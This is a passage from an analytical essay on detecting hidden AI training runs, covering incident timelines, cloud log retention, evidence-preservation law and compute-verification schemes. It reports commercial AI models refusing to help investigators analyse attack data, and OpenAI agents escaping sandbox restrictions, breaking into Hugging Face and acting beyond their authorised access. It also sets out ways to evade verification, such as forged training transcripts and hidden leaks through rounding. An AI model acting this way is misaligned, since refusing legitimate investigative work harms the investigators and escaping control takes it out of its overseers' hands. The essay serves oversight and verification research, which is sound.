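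Hugging Face reconstructed the attack itself in a technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. During the company's first analysis, commercial AI models refused to process the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours rather than days.

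### An alarm in minutes and a stop in hours

After the breach, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it made the claim.

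An incident on 20 September 2026 was a better test. During an OpenAI training run, an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. An alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, so detection was quick enough to meet the new goal. But the automatic stop failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours. A responder therefore has to check that the machines have actually stopped.

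On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers while testing an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

The table has separate rows for the agents' activity in June and July because OpenAI responded very differently to the alerts of 27 June and 19 July.

| Case | Start of activity to alert | Alert to human response | Alert to stop | Time to attribution |
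| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported, but only after repeated violations |
| OpenAI, from administrator access on 26 June | 4–28 hours | Not reported | 8 days | Not reported, but staff identified the right test |
| OpenAI, from internet access on 8 July | 11.5 days | At most 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours to the first shutdowns | One day after the alert |
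| Hugging Face, from the break-in on 11 July | About 2 days | Probably the same day | Probably the same day | About 7 days after the stop |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 3 minutes | About 2.5 hours | OpenAI's own training run |

No stage was consistently the slowest. In June the delay came from a decision, in July from a lack of alerts, and in September from a faulty stop. Better monitoring would have prevented only the July delay.

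### Stolen cloud accounts

Thieves can start using a stolen cloud account within minutes. Amazon Web Services described a campaign in late 2025 in which intruders used stolen customer credentials to mine cryptocurrency and had miners running within ten minutes of first access. The intruders checked how many machines each account was allowed to run, and set some groups of machines to grow from 20 to as many as 999.

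That allowance, called a quota, limits the damage even when a theft is noticed late. A thief using a stolen account with a quota of eight H100s could perform about 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 1,200 such accounts, or one account with a quota of about 9,750 chips.

Quotas offer much less protection when the victim is an AI developer, because the thief can use whatever quota the developer has. A provider could contact the customer through a separate channel when usage jumps suddenly towards the limit or someone asks to raise it. This would be faster than waiting for the customer to complain. A thief who ran 1,000 H100s for a week would add 168,000 chip-hours to the bill, but if the bill arrives monthly, the run may be over before anyone sees the charge.

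### Incidents that never reach the record

The times in the table come only from detected incidents, so they can't provide a detection rate. If owners caught ten incidents within a day and never noticed another ten, the published record would show a typical delay of under a day and omit the ten they missed.

Companies also don't publish everything they detect. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that another OpenAI incident, in which a model posted private test results online, became public at least ten weeks after it happened. It also quotes a view that even the Hugging Face breach seemingly didn't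 have to be reported under the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The Hugging Face case became public partly because the agents' victim was outside OpenAI. Clandestine training on a developer's own chips may have no outside victim and may only delay colleagues waiting for the same GPUs.

### What changes when the run lasts for months

A slow response does less damage when the unauthorised activity is a long training run than when it is a fast intrusion. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By contrast, the 11.5 days it took OpenAI to get its July alert would be only about 8% of the earlier example run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s.

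A long training run gives people more opportunities to notice it, and stopping a single large job is probably simpler than finding thousands of scattered agents. But the owner has to look for saved checkpoints, which can survive the shutdown. Evidence also becomes harder to find over time, since logs may expire before an investigation begins.

The bigger difference is that a training run may never set off these alarms. The agents probed networks, contacted outside services and crashed a server, all of which security tools are built to detect. A training job on a training cluster need not do any of this, so the owner would have to find it by checking which jobs had been approved.

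All these measurements also come from organisations that wanted to stop the activity once they understood it. They are a reasonable guide to how an AI developer might deal with an intruder, an insider or its own agents. But if the developer is hiding a training run from a regulator, the alert goes to the people responsible for the run, who have no reason to respond.

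## Cloud logs and legal powers to preserve them

A developer that ignores its own alarms may still leave records that an investigator can use months later. If it rents its machines, the cloud provider holds some of those records and has less reason to destroy them than the developer does. But the most detailed records tend to be lost first, and the customer often decides whether they are created.

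### What the records show and how long they last

The periods below come from the documentation of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which change their defaults from time to time.

| Record | What it would show | Who holds it | How long by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account and payment data | Who ordered and paid for the chips | Provider | Usually years, for tax and accounting |
| Log of administrative actions | Which account created or deleted machines, and when | Provider, which shows it to the customer | 90 days at Amazon and Microsoft, 400 days at Google |
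| Job scheduler logs | Who started which job on which chips | Usually the customer | The customer's choice |
| Network flow logs | Which machines exchanged how much data | Customer, in its cloud account | Off at all three |
| Log of access to stored files | Who read, copied or deleted a checkpoint | Customer, in its cloud account | Off for ordinary file storage at all three |
| Checkpoints | The model's size and the run's progress | Customer, on the provider's disks | Until the customer deletes them |

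A dated series of checkpoints is probably the best ordinary evidence that a training run took place. The checkpoints' size gives a rough count of the model's parameters, and their dates show how fast training progressed. Investigators also need the access log to tell whether anyone copied a checkpoint off the cluster.

None of these records identifies a person with certainty. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US standards agency, notes that investigators often have only the provider's word to link cloud evidence to an individual. The suspect's computer may supply a better link.

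Suppose an authority learns of the earlier 146-day example run 200 days after it began. A log kept for 90 days would cover only the last 36 days of the run, so the record of who created the cluster would have expired. A 30-day log would cover none of the run, a 180-day log would miss only the first 20 days, and a 400-day log would cover all of it.

Customers can pay to keep logs for longer, and a large AI developer probably does so for its own security. But the developer controls those copies and can delete them. Providers also keep internal records for billing and maintenance, though they generally don't publish how long they keep them.

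When a customer releases a rented machine, everything in its memory and on its fast internal disks is lost, including any recent logs the training software may have put on those disks. Amazon and Google also delete the machine's start-up disk by default. Files in separate storage stay until the customer deletes them. Google then keeps them for seven more days by default, while Amazon removes them permanently unless the customer has turned on a feature that saves old versions. Herman and colleagues list recovering deleted data as one of the difficulties of cloud forensics, because many customers share the same storage systems.

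### How to preserve a cluster

Herman and colleagues describe an eight-step forensic process that begins with legal authority for the search and ends with presenting the findings, usually to a court. For a suspicious run on rented chips, the preservation part might go like this:

1. The investigator obtains legal authority, or the provider confirms that its contract allows it to act.
2. The provider blocks traffic between the cluster and the outside world, but leaves the power on and the chips connected to each other. It also suspends the customer's power to delete files and stops existing logs from expiring.
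3. Investigators copy the most perishable evidence first: memory, then the disks inside the machines, then separate storage.
4. They compute a hash of each original and each copy, and check that the two match.
5. They write down who collected each item, when and how, and everyone who handles it afterwards. This is the chain of custody.
6. They store the copies in an account that neither the suspect nor the cluster's administrators can reach.

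The provider has to leave the links between the chips alone because a training job normally crashes within minutes if its chips can't exchange results, and the crash releases the memory that investigators want to copy.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, so anyone can check years later that a copy is unaltered. The hash can't show that the file was accurate when it was copied. If a suspect edited a log before an investigator computed its hash, the hash won't reveal the edit.

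Protection therefore has to start before anyone suspects anything. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024) suggests, as one example of forensic readiness, a tool that checks log files against digitally signed hashes taken earlier. If an attacker deletes an entry afterwards, the log no longer matches. This check protects a cloud provider from a tenant, but an owner who holds the signing key can sign falsified logs, which is why some researchers want cryptographic records of the training itself.

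The amount of data is also a problem. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the memory of 20,000 H100s holds 1.6 petabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to save at a terabyte a second. Much of this data is duplicated, because groups of chips hold copies of the same weights, so a sample of the machines may be enough. But a GPU's memory is harder to read from outside than a computer's main memory. Investigators may do better to make the training program save a checkpoint, if they can do so without relying on the suspect.

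All of this depends on the provider's staff, who are the first people able to act. Herman and colleagues doubt that providers are always competent or trustworthy enough for this, and say that the employees who keep the records may know little about evidence. Timestamps may also differ between systems, or be missing, as they were from the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

### Stopping the run or keeping the evidence

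Switching off the machines is the quickest way to stop a run, but it destroys whatever is in their memory. This matters most when the customer has encrypted the checkpoints and keeps the key elsewhere. The weights survive in the checkpoints, but the copy of the key in memory may be an investigator's only way to read them. Memory may also hold the running program and its open connections to other sites, which could reveal the rest of a run divided among several providers.

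A provider that has just found a months-long run in its third week should usually copy the machines' memory before stopping them, because a run that long advances little during the copying. Even if copying the evidence took a full day, the example run would advance by only 0.7%.

That advice fails if the run is about to finish, or if someone is copying the weights out or breaking into other systems. Isolation stops the copying if it blocks every route out, but it does not stop an intruder who already controls machines inside the boundary. It also alerts the suspect, who may start destroying evidence at any other clusters they have. Investigators who expect this need to act at all the sites at once.

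The UK's National Cyber Security Centre faced the same choice in 2023, when hackers broke into the email of several British organisations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), it had to decide whether to disable the compromised environment or leave it running so that it could study the intrusion further and check that the hackers couldn't return if the first repairs failed.

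Stopping an intruder can also produce evidence. The hackers had been signing their own login credentials with a stolen Microsoft key. After Microsoft cancelled the key, its own systems stopped using it, so any further use had to come from the hackers. Their continued attempts to use it helped Microsoft work out the extent of the intrusion. A provider could similarly cancel a stolen cloud account's credentials but keep recording attempts to use them.

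### What missing logs cost in the Microsoft case

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and private experts, gives the best-documented account of what happens when a cloud provider's logs are missing. Its report describes how hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and considers China-based, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals in May and June 2023. They took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone.

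The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox. Its staff had written a rule to search this log for unusual access, and the rule raised alerts on 16 June. Few other victims, if any, had bought the log.

Victims without the extra logging could not investigate what had already happened. Microsoft turned it on for them once it knew they were victims, but it recorded only later activity. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June. Audit logs it supplied later put the first access on 6 June. The department asked for the records that Microsoft's internal teams had used, but received only part of them and couldn't make a complete assessment. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

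The start of the intrusion is uncertain too. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the hackers may have been active earlier, since the standard logs went back only 30 days and could not show activity before that. Logs this short would also make it hard for an investigator to estimate the total compute of a hidden training run, because the estimate depends on when the run began.

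The most serious gap was that Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the hackers obtained the stolen key, which it had created in 2016. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and were still working on them nine months later. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had most probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key was in any such file, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. Until then, customers were judging their own risk by an explanation that Microsoft's logs could not confirm or rule out.

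By 21 June, five days after the alerts, the US government had used legal process to get a copy of a disk from the American company that hosted the hackers' server. The copy showed that another State Department account had been compromised. Someone hiding a training run may rent from several companies, and any one of them could hold similar evidence on a disk.

The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, at no extra charge, and keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, it wanted logs from the life of the key and at least two years beyond, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable types. These recommendations are not binding. The 90-day administrative logs at Amazon and Microsoft fall short of the six-month standard, and the access logs that are off by default don't meet it at all.

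### Powers to freeze records

Section 2703(f) of Title 18 of the US Code is the quickest American tool. It lets a federal, state or local authority require a provider to preserve records and other evidence while the authority seeks a court order or other legal process. No judge has to approve the request. The provider must keep the material for 90 days, and for another 90 if the authority renews the request. The authority can't look at the material until it serves the legal process on the provider.

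The law covers companies that provide communications services, or that offer storage or processing to the public, so a company that rents out GPUs should qualify. A developer that trains on its own cluster doesn't offer that cluster to the public, so investigators would need a warrant or subpoena to get its training logs. A preservation request covers only records the provider already has, so it can keep a 90-day log from expiring but can't recover flow logs if nobody had turned on flow logging.

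The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state send a preservation order directly to a provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever it stores the data. The provider must preserve the data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. If the authority requests the data during that period, the provider must keep preserving them after it ends.

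These orders are available only in criminal cases. They could help to catch a thief who trained a model on a stolen cloud account, but not a developer who failed to tell the European Commission about a training run, because that is an administrative violation. In such a case, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, which has the most reason to hide evidence. The regulation also covers processing services only if storing data is a defining part of what the customer buys. Large clouds clearly meet this test, but a company that rents out bare GPUs might argue that it doesn't.

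### Duties to keep records without being asked

US export regulations require the parties to a controlled sale to keep records of it for five years. If BIS or another agency asks for a record, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years are up. National Law Review reports that, under the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS also expects sellers to keep records of the customer checks at the foreign data centres they supply. These records would show who was supposed to be using the chips but not what the chips did, because scheduler logs aren't records of a sale.

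Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule against tampering with evidence. After a serious incident, the developer of a high-risk AI system (the "provider" in the Act) must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the article applies to systems on the EU market, so it wouldn't protect evidence of a hidden run whose model hasn't been released. It also restricts only the developer's investigation, so the cloud provider could still reuse the machines.

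American state laws on frontier AI also address developers. California's requires those who train models above 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's will allow 72 hours. California's law also has a narrow record-keeping duty, under which a developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years. The law doesn't require developers to keep training logs, and an unapproved run isn't in itself a reportable incident.

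| Rule | Cloud provider | Developer on its own cluster | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US preservation request | Bound | Not bound for its training logs | Existing records, for 90 to 180 days |
| EU preservation order | Bound, in criminal cases | Generally not bound | Existing data, for 60 to 90 days or until handed over |
| US export record-keeping | Bound if it takes part in a controlled sale | Bound if it takes part in a controlled sale | Records of the sale, for five years |
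| AI Act, Article 73(6) | Not bound | Bound, for high-risk systems on the market | The system's state after a serious incident |
| California's frontier AI law | Not bound | Bound above 10^26 FLOP | Full versions of safety documents, for five years |

None of these rules requires anyone to keep a training run's allocation, scheduler or network logs before an investigator asks for them. EU cybersecurity rules require cloud providers to keep security logs but let each provider decide how long. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a stronger duty that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers able to train a frontier model and keep the IP addresses and times of their access.

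American law punishes anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one they only expect. But prosecutors have to prove that intent. If a log expired on schedule after 30 days, the developer can say it was following its policy, which is a good defence unless it had a duty to keep the log for longer.

### Objections to keeping logs for longer

Keeping logs for a long time means storing records of many people who have done nothing wrong. The EU's data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and in 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store everyone's traffic data for six months to two years. Scheduler and access logs contain engineers' names and working hours. They also show how a developer trains its models, which would make them a target for theft.

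A duty aimed at clandestine training could apply only to customers above a compute threshold, few of whom are individuals, and only to allocations, times and volumes of data rather than the contents of the work. Codes could replace employees' names, as Seferis and Fist propose for customers' names. These measures answer most of the privacy objection but not the worry about theft, since an archive that covers only frontier developers is a more attractive target than one that covers everybody. A provider could reduce that risk by storing the archive offline.

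Herman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 architecture that a system built to make forensics easier may cost more to run. For the records discussed here, storage is a small part of that cost. If each of 20,000 chips reported nine eight-byte readings a second, the example run would produce about 18 terabytes. Storing that for two years would cost less than $10,000 at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, while renting the chips for the run would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Network flow logs could be much larger, though a provider could keep hourly totals instead of a record of every connection.

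Staff to analyse the logs are the larger expense. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations with the mailbox log analysed it in detail, because it was so large, and that smaller organisations would struggle to do so. The State Department's detection rule drew on three years of experience with unusual access to its mailboxes. Catching a training run in progress would require similar work on cluster logs. Logs kept only to reconstruct a run afterwards need much less attention, as long as someone regularly checks that they are still being recorded.

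## Records designed to prove what a cluster computed

A developer that runs its own cluster can falsify its logs before anyone hashes them, so several researchers have proposed records that come from the training itself. A model's weights at any point depend on all the training before it, so a developer that lies about a run must also produce weights consistent with the false account.

### Snapshots from the chips

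In Shavit's 2023 scheme, the chips record fragments of the model they are training, and inspectors later ask the developer to explain them:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and saves a copy of the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
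3. Inspectors choose some of the developer's chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching transcript. The inspectors then test whether that training would really have produced those weights.

Snapshots must be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each one. A chip usually holds only part of a large model, but even that part contains millions of weights or more, and a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same values.

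The owner has unlimited physical access to the chips and may be able to defeat the firmware's protections. Shavit expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. Deciding which chips must take snapshots is harder, because the firmware has no simple way to distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling. Shavit concludes that until someone solves this, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the scheme would prove nothing about those chips.

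### How many chips to inspect

If a fraction *p* of a developer's chips took part in a hidden run, one random inspection misses the run with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* inspections all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips and used 20,000 of them, so *p* is 0.2. Ten inspections would all miss with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%.

| Chips in the hidden run | Chips in total | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
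| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 230 |
| 20,000 | 10 million | 1,151 |

Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that took part but happened not to save a snapshot. It multiplies *p* by 1 − e^(−*f* × *T_m*), where *f* is the number of snapshots per chip per day and *T_m* is the number of days between inspections. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, this factor is 0.95, and the chance that ten inspections miss the run rises from 11% to 12%. A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors return every month.

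A snapshot proves that a run broke a compute limit only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit. Shavit's calculation therefore covers runs of at least twice the limit. A run that exceeds the limit by 10% is above it for only the last eleventh of its time, so most of its snapshots would look lawful. Inspectors can compensate by setting their own threshold below the limit.

If several companies pool their chips for one run, inspectors have to treat all the companies' chips as a single stock. Shavit's earlier figure of 77,000 inspections a year for runs of about 10^25 FLOP rises to about 232,000 for a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector does 1,000 inspections a year, that requires about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

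### Checking the transcript

The inspectors also need a way to detect a false transcript. Repeating the whole training run would show whether the transcript was true, but it would take as much compute as the original.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed re-running only parts of a training run to settle disputes about who had trained a model, for example after a theft. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the recorded training from the earlier one, and checks that the result is close to the later one. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model, because it is hard to run training backwards from the finished weights.

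*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) challenged this claim. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two well-known kinds of attack. A forger can choose starting weights that look random but are already close to the finished model, which leaves only a short stretch of training to fake. Or the forger can construct training examples that push the weights in whatever direction the false record requires.

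Clandestine training is also a harder case than theft, because a developer hiding a violation has the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than it spent on the run. A thief has never seen the real transcript and wants to forge one cheaply.

Choi and colleagues call their version of the problem "proof-of-training-data". Their main defence against both attacks is to make the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, so that it can't choose them later to fit a false story. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the training data don't exist when the run begins. This is a serious gap because frontier developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

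Choi and colleagues also found a low-compute test for invented checkpoints. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that the developer says came just before it. They observed the effect in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger Pythia model than in the smaller one.

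The same test gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped in training. The verifier measures how much the model's predictions of each text improved between two checkpoints, and finds the level of improvement that 10% of unseen texts fall below. If the developer had skipped all the declared texts, about 10% of them would also fall below that level. If only 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 0.04 / 0.10, or 40%, of them.

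Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning and can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. If that held at frontier scale, checking the earlier example of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s would take about 900,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 38 days. But Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristic and "not provably robust". A verifier who checks only samples will also miss a change to a few training texts, which matters if those texts made the model dangerous.

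### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Two designs from 2026 work with existing AI chips, so they don't depend on new firmware. Both use network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, which are also one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a complete system for two rival states:

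1. A splitter in the optical cable sends a copy of the cluster's outside traffic to a tap, which hashes it. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a list of what each part of it contains.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre.
4. At least three groups of computers, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party, check the data against the hashes and re-run the computation.
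5. They release a verdict only if they all agree.

The hashes are cryptographic commitments, so the operator can't rewrite the record once the verifier has them. The operator also doesn't know which parts of the record it will have to explain, and it fails the check if it can't produce data that matches the hashes.

The same sampling formula applies here. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,000 random checks would all miss them with probability 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of records, which is why the verifier needs to re-run so little.

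But these checks sample only what crossed the cable, and a training run can go on for months without sending anything out. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of hidden computing out, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't directly prevent the computing itself. Someone could also carry the weights out of the building on a hard drive, so both designs need guards and physical monitoring.

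Monitoring the network between the chips would detect training more directly, but that network carries far more data, so Cankaya thinks taps there would probably have to record random samples. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably at that network's speeds.

### How much data, and what exists so far

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that only answers users. If each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token travels in its own 200-byte message, the cluster sends out 40 gigabytes a second. Over a year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic, and the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

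This estimate is deliberately high. Hashing larger blocks, compressing the traffic or putting several tokens in each message could reduce the volumes by orders of magnitude. But the cost covers only one copy on bare drives, not the machines and staff needed to run them.

The device that would record this traffic doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the 40 gigabytes a second in their example. They note that other researchers have built similar equipment that handles 100 gigabits a second, and they expect a small team to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months. That seems plausible for a working device, but testing whether a hostile government could defeat it would take much longer.

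Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### Why a re-run may not match

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add huge quantities of numbers, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how much work the chip is doing at once.

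Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow. Jia and colleagues therefore re-run short segments and accept results that are close to the recorded ones but not identical. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment. The verifier has to allow enough mismatch for honest developers to pass, but not so much that a forged record could pass too.

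A tolerance for rounding differences can also let an operator leak secrets. The operator could encode a hidden message by slightly changing the words in a chatbot's answers, and the verifier would attribute the changes to rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way even when the verifier re-runs the work. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days. This assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that the operator's accomplices receive every answer, so the real leak would probably be much smaller.

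The better solution is to remove the differences. Cankaya argues that a re-run can match exactly if the operator avoids software in which the order of addition can vary between runs, and records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on other hardware and demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The program is slow, and the demonstration covered inference, not training.

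Some mismatches will still have innocent causes, such as a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even rare faults would regularly cause false alarms. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every alarm as cheating, but accepting malfunction as an excuse would let a cheat use it too. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

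### Accounting for every chip-hour

A verifier may confirm that all the declared work was genuine and still miss a run the operator left out. Compute accounting is meant to close this gap by requiring the declared work to add up to everything the chips could have done. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if the declared work would have kept the cluster busy, the operator had no time or spare capacity for anything else.

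A cluster of 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose its operator declares the following:

| Use | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Training a declared model | 10.00 million |
| Answering users | 2.50 million |
| Repairs, restarts and idle time | 1.18 million |
| Unexplained | 0.72 million |

The unexplained part is only 5% of the total, but at 40% utilisation it would provide about 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. If it stayed at 5% for a year, it would be enough for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

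An operator who wants to hide more can exaggerate how long the declared work took. Suppose it reports training at 30% utilisation when it achieved 40%. The work declared as 10 million chip-hours then took only 7.5 million, and the other 2.5 million would provide about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. A utilisation of 30% wouldn't look suspicious, since honest developers have reported both higher and lower figures.

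The verifier therefore has to find out how efficiently the chips worked. It could time samples of the declared work on identical hardware. Cankaya suggests that the rounding errors could also help, because they depend on the batch size and on how the operator divided the work among chips. But the draft contains little about how accurate such an estimate would be, and refers to research not yet published. Until someone measures the estimate's error, nobody can know whether compute accounting would catch a gap of 5% or only one of 30%.

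Cankaya also suggests checking that a machine has no room for hidden work. The verifier fills the machine's spare memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it and times the replies. If the operator has deleted some of the data to make room for another model, the machine must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, so the verifier could do this only occasionally. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can tell over a network which server's memory a reply came from.

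### Keeping the developer's secrets

A training transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Choi and colleagues assume the verifier will keep it confidential, and they leave the problem to later work. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the transcript itself onto the trusted cluster, which runs the checks and reports only whether they succeeded.

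Rival states may never agree on such a cluster. Cankaya notes that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the circuit's layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but have succeeded only with very simple devices. Cankaya's design therefore has at least three groups of computers, and no single group needs every party's trust.

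Small leaks remain possible. A compromised computer could leak one bit of information by giving a wrong answer to block the verdict, so the parties would need to agree on how many such failures to tolerate. Hashes can also give away short messages. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets of data together.

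Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. They let an operator prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the declared requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips. The example also covers only inference.

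### Clusters that nobody has declared

All these records come from machines that the verifier knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computing out of their design. Shavit's scheme depends on an international directory of chip owners, in which the last known owner would be responsible for any chip that disappeared. Like any chip registry, it would miss older chips that their owners chose not to declare.

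A monitored cluster could still reveal a hidden one. Cankaya's system can check whether each model an operator runs is on an approved list, so a model trained in secret would fail the check if its owner ran it on the monitored cluster. The owner could avoid this by also running the model on hidden chips, but would then need enough of them to serve the model's users.

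## What a released model's weights reveal about its training

On 23 February 2026, a senior official in the Trump administration said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced generation. The United States bars companies from shipping these chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The official published no evidence and wouldn't say how the government got this information. DeepSeek didn't respond to requests for comment.

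Other accusations had the same weakness. In December 2025, unnamed sources told the news site The Information that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia calls report of China’s DeepSeek using banned Blackwell chips ‘far-fetched’* reports that Nvidia replied that such smuggling seemed "far-fetched" and that it had seen no proof. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand.

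In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (12 November 2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue finds traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of six models from four Chinese developers. He used only files the developers had published, without leaked documents or insider accounts.

### How starting values depend on the chip

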